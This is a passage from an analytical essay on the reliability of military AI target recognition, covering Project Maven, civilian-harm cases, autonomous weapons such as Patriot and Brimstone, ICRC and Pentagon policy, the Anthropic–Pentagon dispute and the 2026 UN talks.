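| December 2017 | People, cars and building types in ScanEagle video, Middle East | About 60% correct, then about 80% | Deep Blue Horizon |
| From late 2017 | Objects in drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Undated | Models that worked in Afghanistan, moved to the Philippines | From 70% to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
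| 2022 | Military equipment in Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Published 2024 | Objects in tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% | Bloomberg |

The first two rows may be consistent with each other. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong. None of these reports gives both a detection probability and a false-alarm rate, which Dougherty considered the minimum for a meaningful claim.

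The drop in the Philippines is the same problem that Shaya measured in radar images. The models had been trained on images of people and objects on dusty yellow ground, and now had to find them in green jungle. In Ukraine, the models could not recognize objects in snow or tell working tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. The team collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models, sometimes overnight. Scores recovered, though Manson does not say by how much.

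*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. That is a hundred times the rate in SAIP's test at Redstone, although a battlefield full of wrecks is much harder to search than the Alabama countryside. On its best day in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 267 "points of interest", the American euphemism for possible targets. At ten per square kilometer, the models would have produced that many false detections in just 27 square kilometers. If the rate was similar in 2022, analysts or other software must have discarded a great many detections.

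No accuracy figure from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Stanley's May 2026 statement includes the numbers of targets and users but no error rates. Manson told The Wire China that models trained to recognize Chinese ships were still less accurate than anyone would want, and that a splash of seawater on a drone boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. The 2024 scores are a poor guide to the military's current models, because computer vision has improved since and the Ukraine models got better within weeks or months. But nobody outside the program can check how much better the current models are.

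### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Maven's supporters usually point to its speed and the labor it saves. The best-known comparison is in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is considered by many the most efficient in US military history.

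Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched an exercise, but the study does not define "performance". The 2003 cell worked in a real war, whereas Scarlet Dragon ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The headcounts may not cover the same jobs, since the figure of 20 leaves out the engineers at the 21 or more companies building and adjusting the software. A hundredfold reduction in staff is therefore doubtful, though even a tenfold one would be remarkable.

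The Army's next goal was to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before the system, but does not say where the earlier figure comes from. Manson, who has reported that the military used the system in the war, told Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

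The pace of the campaign suggests that she is right to be careful. By her count, US forces had struck about 6,000 targets after ten days, and the White House put the total after 38 days at more than 13,000. The average therefore fell from about 600 a day in the first ten days to about 250 a day afterward. This may be because planners had picked many of the early targets before the war, but a shortage of munitions or of remaining targets would produce the same slowdown. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from about 1,000 without them, which would mean that software did not limit the number of strikes.

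The military has adopted the system. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. Feinberg's memo promised "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). SAIP apparently never got that far. This suggests that commanders find the software useful, but the user counts also include officers who open the map to check on supplies.

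### Better recognition or better plumbing?

Stanley gives recognition only part of the credit. He told Congress that the idea of using models to sift video and alert analysts was "correct but insufficient", because good detections were of little use to people working with PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. He says the real breakthrough was building the software around the way people make decisions. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones.

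In an interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analyzing it. If that was true, a perfect recognizer that eliminated the analysis would have saved 3% of their time, while halving the time spent gathering data would have saved nearly half. These are offhand estimates, though, and watching hours of video for a truck could count as either gathering data or analyzing it.

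The evidence from Ukraine is better. The recognition models did badly there at first, and Manson told Hendrix that the technology "still wasn't good enough", yet the military found the Maven Smart System very helpful. Much of its value must therefore have come from something other than accurate detections. Access to satellite imagery was probably one source. Probasco notes that the Army units that coordinate artillery and air strikes could not easily get this imagery without the software.

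An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave recognition far more credit, telling Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times. But CSIS uses the same factor of ten for the Maven Smart System as a whole, so it is unclear what the official was measuring. In another case, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. That speed could have saved a life, but a replay of one chosen clip doesn't show how often the software would have missed him or raised a false alarm.

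Nobody has published a fair test, which would have the same cell run the same exercise with and without the detections. For now, joining the data looks like the main reason strikes take less time to plan, while recognition matters most for finding things in places where nobody was looking.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Faster targeting could also mean more civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, looked for signs of this in Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the counts, and the last row is calculated by dividing them.

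| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to about 31 of 153. But if strikes were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

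Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI.

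It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven during those two years. The military has not disclosed which strikes Maven assisted, and the operators there had at first disconnected it. The models should at least have been suited to the terrain, since their first training data included thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. But the data cannot show that Maven increased harm, and The Intercept's article acknowledges that other factors contributed.

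The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, of whom the US military has confirmed only five. The new study's minimum of 104 deaths in four years is higher than Airwars' minimum for nearly nineteen years, so the study probably includes reports that Airwars excluded as too weak, or newer assessments.

The Intercept's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told the reporters that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures for Somalia.

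### A vehicle in Barisha

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is better documented. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

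The strike killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told NPR that it blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the recognizer correctly found a vehicle, as it was built to do. The error was mistaking the people inside for enemies, which no vehicle detector could have prevented, however accurate. Better detection may even have made the strike possible, since the observers had missed the vehicle.

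### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it is unclear whether AI played a role.

The official explanation is outdated intelligence. The school had once been part of a military base, and according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, US intelligence maps did not show that it had long been civilian. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Klare's summary of the assessment also mentions that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account, and Klare does not explain the difference.

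Critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign generally. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that human approval could become a formality because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, though news organizations documented the destruction of civilian sites.

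The two explanations of Minab are compatible. The school could have got onto the target list because of an old map and stayed there because the review was hurried. Target recognition software need not have been involved, because a building at a known address can become a target without software finding it in an image. To settle what part AI played in the strike, investigators would have to publish how the school got onto the list, who checked it and how long they took.

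## What does the record show in the debate over autonomous weapons?

Maven's software marks a vehicle, and a person decides whether to attack it. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target, without a person deciding on each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this description a "target profile" in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A profile might be the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction.

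If such a weapon misidentifies a target, it therefore attacks the wrong thing unless a supervisor notices in time to stop it. The definition is broad enough to include land mines, whose target profile may be only a weight, and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. The ICRC finds that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always under human supervision.

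### Seekers with narrow target sets

Anti-radiation weapons have one of the easiest recognition tasks in war because they home in on radar transmissions, and few civilian objects emit similar signals. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar of the right kind, then dives into it. But a radar's signal does not always show which side the radar belongs to. On March 24, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at an American Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his plane. Nobody was hurt. The pilot chose that target himself, but a weapon programmed only to recognize air-defense radar could have made the same mistake.

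Brimstone, a British missile built to stop columns of tanks, carries a small radar with a wavelength of about three millimeters and compares the echoes with those expected from armored vehicles. The crew can set it to begin searching only beyond a certain point, so that it passes over friendly troops, and to destroy itself if it finds no match. In Afghanistan, where British rules required a person to control the attack, the Royal Air Force had a laser seeker added so that someone could mark the target with a laser.

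How often such a weapon hits the wrong thing depends heavily on where its user sends it. Suppose that it attacks the first match it finds. With *f* for false alarms per square kilometer, *P* for detection probability and *d* for real targets per square kilometer, the share of its attacks that hit non-targets is roughly

*f* / (*f* + *P d*).

In tests, SAIP had a detection probability of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per square kilometer. At those rates, about 1% of attacks on a column with ten vehicles per square kilometer would hit the wrong thing. With one vehicle in every 20 square kilometers, 71% would. These are not Brimstone's error rates, but the same reasoning applies to it. A missile that is safe enough to use against a Soviet tank division could be too dangerous to fire at a few vehicles hidden in farmland.

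### What the drones in Ukraine recognize

Many of the drones in Ukraine that people call autonomous do not choose their targets. A pilot flies a small drone by video link until he sees a target, such as a truck. Jamming or a hill often cuts the link in the last few hundred meters, so newer drones carry software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks the truck on his screen, and the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers toward it. The software needs no library of vehicles and does not have to classify the object as a truck.

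Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the think tank CSIS, reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures are rough and aren't broken down by target, weather or jamming. They also measure tracking. Most of the drones that used to miss had lost their signal or had an unskilled pilot, problems that have little to do with classifying targets.

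The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks onto a target that a person has chosen. There is less evidence on weapons that select targets themselves. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial Nvidia computer. The service had examined the drone's hardware, which can show what the drone is equipped to do but not how often it picks the right target.

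Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases that same month is good evidence for autonomous guidance but weak evidence that machine selection works, though it is sometimes cited as proof. According to Ukraine's security service, some of the 117 drones lost their signal and continued under AI guidance along planned routes to designated targets. People had designated those targets in advance, and large aircraft parked in the open at known airfields are about as easy as targets get. The attack therefore reveals little about how a drone would do searching a village for an armored car.

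### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, an American air-defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The system classified the targets, and the crews had very little time to respond.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The criteria for that label were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

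The inquiry also found that the crew had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the soldiers could not check their screen against anyone else's. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the operators saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

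The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against the massed missile attack the Army had designed Patriot to counter, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended involving operators more, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

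Its report also explains how a rare error could still kill people. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in a shootdown. But Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of its eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The rate of error per sortie was low, but the share of targets that were friendly was high because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. A search for a few vehicles in a large area produces mostly false alarms for the same reason.

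### A correct label and an unlawful attack

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons, thinks better recognizers would not solve the main problem. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that a robot's sensors might show that something is a human being but not much more. He adds that programmers have no definition of a civilian to put into software, because the law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Soldiers make up for this with common sense and awareness of the situation, which he says robots lack.

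Some of that argument is now out of date. AI models in 2026 can describe a photograph of a man with his hands up, and a neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down a definition first. Recognizers' failures in new terrain are a better reason for doubt, because a machine that cannot recognize vehicles there cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. That is an empirical problem, and more varied training data or better sensors might solve it.

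The legal problem would remain even with perfect recognition. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight. A recognizer that labels a tank "T-72" is correct even when the crew is climbing out to surrender. The ICRC adds that the signs of surrender vary. The United States and Canada are among the countries that treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A soldier bending to lay down his rifle may also look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it.

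An image does not always contain the fact that decides whether a person may be attacked. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A camera cannot detect his intent. A soldier watching him may not know it either, but can question him, follow him or call someone. A weapon with a target profile and a few minutes of battery life has fewer ways to establish it.

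### People also misidentify targets

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replies that soldiers set a low standard. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. He argues that a robot would not be angry or afraid, and could hold its fire until it was sure because it would not need to protect itself. Arkin expects robots working beside soldiers to follow the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly, in some narrow kinds of mission. He has supported a moratorium until they can.

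People also misidentify targets. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew reported that it was descending toward them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in daylight, misidentified them as Soviet-built Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. It would be unfair to compare a recognizer with a soldier who never makes such mistakes.

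A fair test would give people and machines the same images and the same time to look at them. The few available comparisons, including the Army's tests of Maven and the infrared work that Ratches reviewed, favor people on accuracy and machines on speed. Because those results come from older software, they count against the idea that machines had overtaken people by then, but not against Arkin's prediction that they might.

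Arkin's point about self-protection fits the Tornado case well. The crew fired because they believed a missile was coming at them, and according to the inquiry, a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. An unmanned battery could have waited without putting a crew at risk. But Patriot batteries usually defend other people, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Not having to protect itself is a greater advantage for a robot that can move closer and take another look.

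Arkin cares about how many civilians die. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers under the same conditions, he would think it wrong not to use them. The ICRC would still object if a commander could not know whom the weapon would strike, because it reads the law as requiring a person to judge each attack in its context.

### What human approval is worth

Keeping a person in the decision, which many governments would regard as solving the problem, did not prevent the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado. The soldiers had one minute to decide, no independent information, and a label from a computer they had learned to trust.

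Psychologists have measured automation bias outside the military. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. Students followed the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong. Trained crews may do better than students, but they also work under fire.

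People sometimes distrust machines as well as trusting them too much. Tank crews and the analysts in Somalia switched off recognizers that raised too many false alarms. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew more.

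Human approval is hard to assess without knowing how much time and information the person has. Someone with a second sensor and ten minutes can properly check the software's work, but someone who has to clear a target every 72 seconds, the pace implied by the Army's goal for Maven, may mostly be confirming what the software has already marked. The ICRC leaves such decision-support software out of its paper on autonomous weapons, so the limits it proposes there would not apply to Maven, however good the human approvals are.

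### Limits or testing

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require a human supervisor who can step in.

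The way recognizers perform clearly supports the limits on area and duration. A smaller area means fewer false alarms, and a shorter search leaves less time for a bus to drive in or a crew to surrender. Keeping civilians out of the area prevents more harm than either limit, because most false alarms would then be objects such as rocks and sheds.

The evidence supports the limit on targets less clearly. The ICRC says a weapon is unlikely to confuse a submarine with a merchant ship, whereas a utility truck taken over by soldiers looks like the trucks that carry refugees. But SAIP's recognizer usually mistook a Humvee for an armored carrier, a type of vehicle on the ICRC's list of permissible targets. The limit therefore protects people only to the extent that the recognizer can tell permissible targets from other objects.

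US policy relies more on testing. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and must test it again after significant changes. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

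Realistic testing is the right remedy for recognizers that do well only in familiar conditions, but an enemy can choose where to fight, and Maven's models in Ukraine sometimes needed retraining overnight. If an autonomous weapon needed new models that often, its users would have to choose between testing thoroughly and using a recognizer suited to current conditions, such as snow. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, so reviewers decide what counts as "appropriate" and "realistic".

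The Pentagon's policy also does not require senior review for some supervised systems that defend bases against fast or massed attacks, and Patriot seems to fit that description. The policy treats a homing missile as semi-autonomous if the operator has selected a particular group of targets, even if the missile picks the individual vehicle. Brimstone could therefore count as an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition but not the Pentagon's.

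### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, reliability also became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Claude, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement published by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 26, the company called frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". On March 4, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

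Anthropic did not ask for a permanent ban. In its statement, it called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and conceded that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense. It had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but said the department had not accepted. Its position is close to Arkin's and further from the Red Cross's. The failures of target recognizers support the company's caution only indirectly, because the weapons described above use specialized seekers and small networks, not large general models like Claude.

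The courts have not ruled on whether autonomous weapons would work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk unlawful in August and described it as punishment of a government critic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Anthropic had used "unreliable" to mean that the model might make mistakes, while the Pentagon worried that it might refuse to work.

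Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to grant one, but the court had not decided by November 20. Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled.

### The UN talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

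Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by about two in the morning on the last night, Saturday, November 21, supporters of a treaty had given up the word "protocol". The draft now read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

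Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both countries, though all the specific objections he reports from the final night came from Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from both countries. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Countries that want binding rules could write them outside the convention, as countries did in 1997 with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A separate treaty would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined, and neither has joined the mine treaty.
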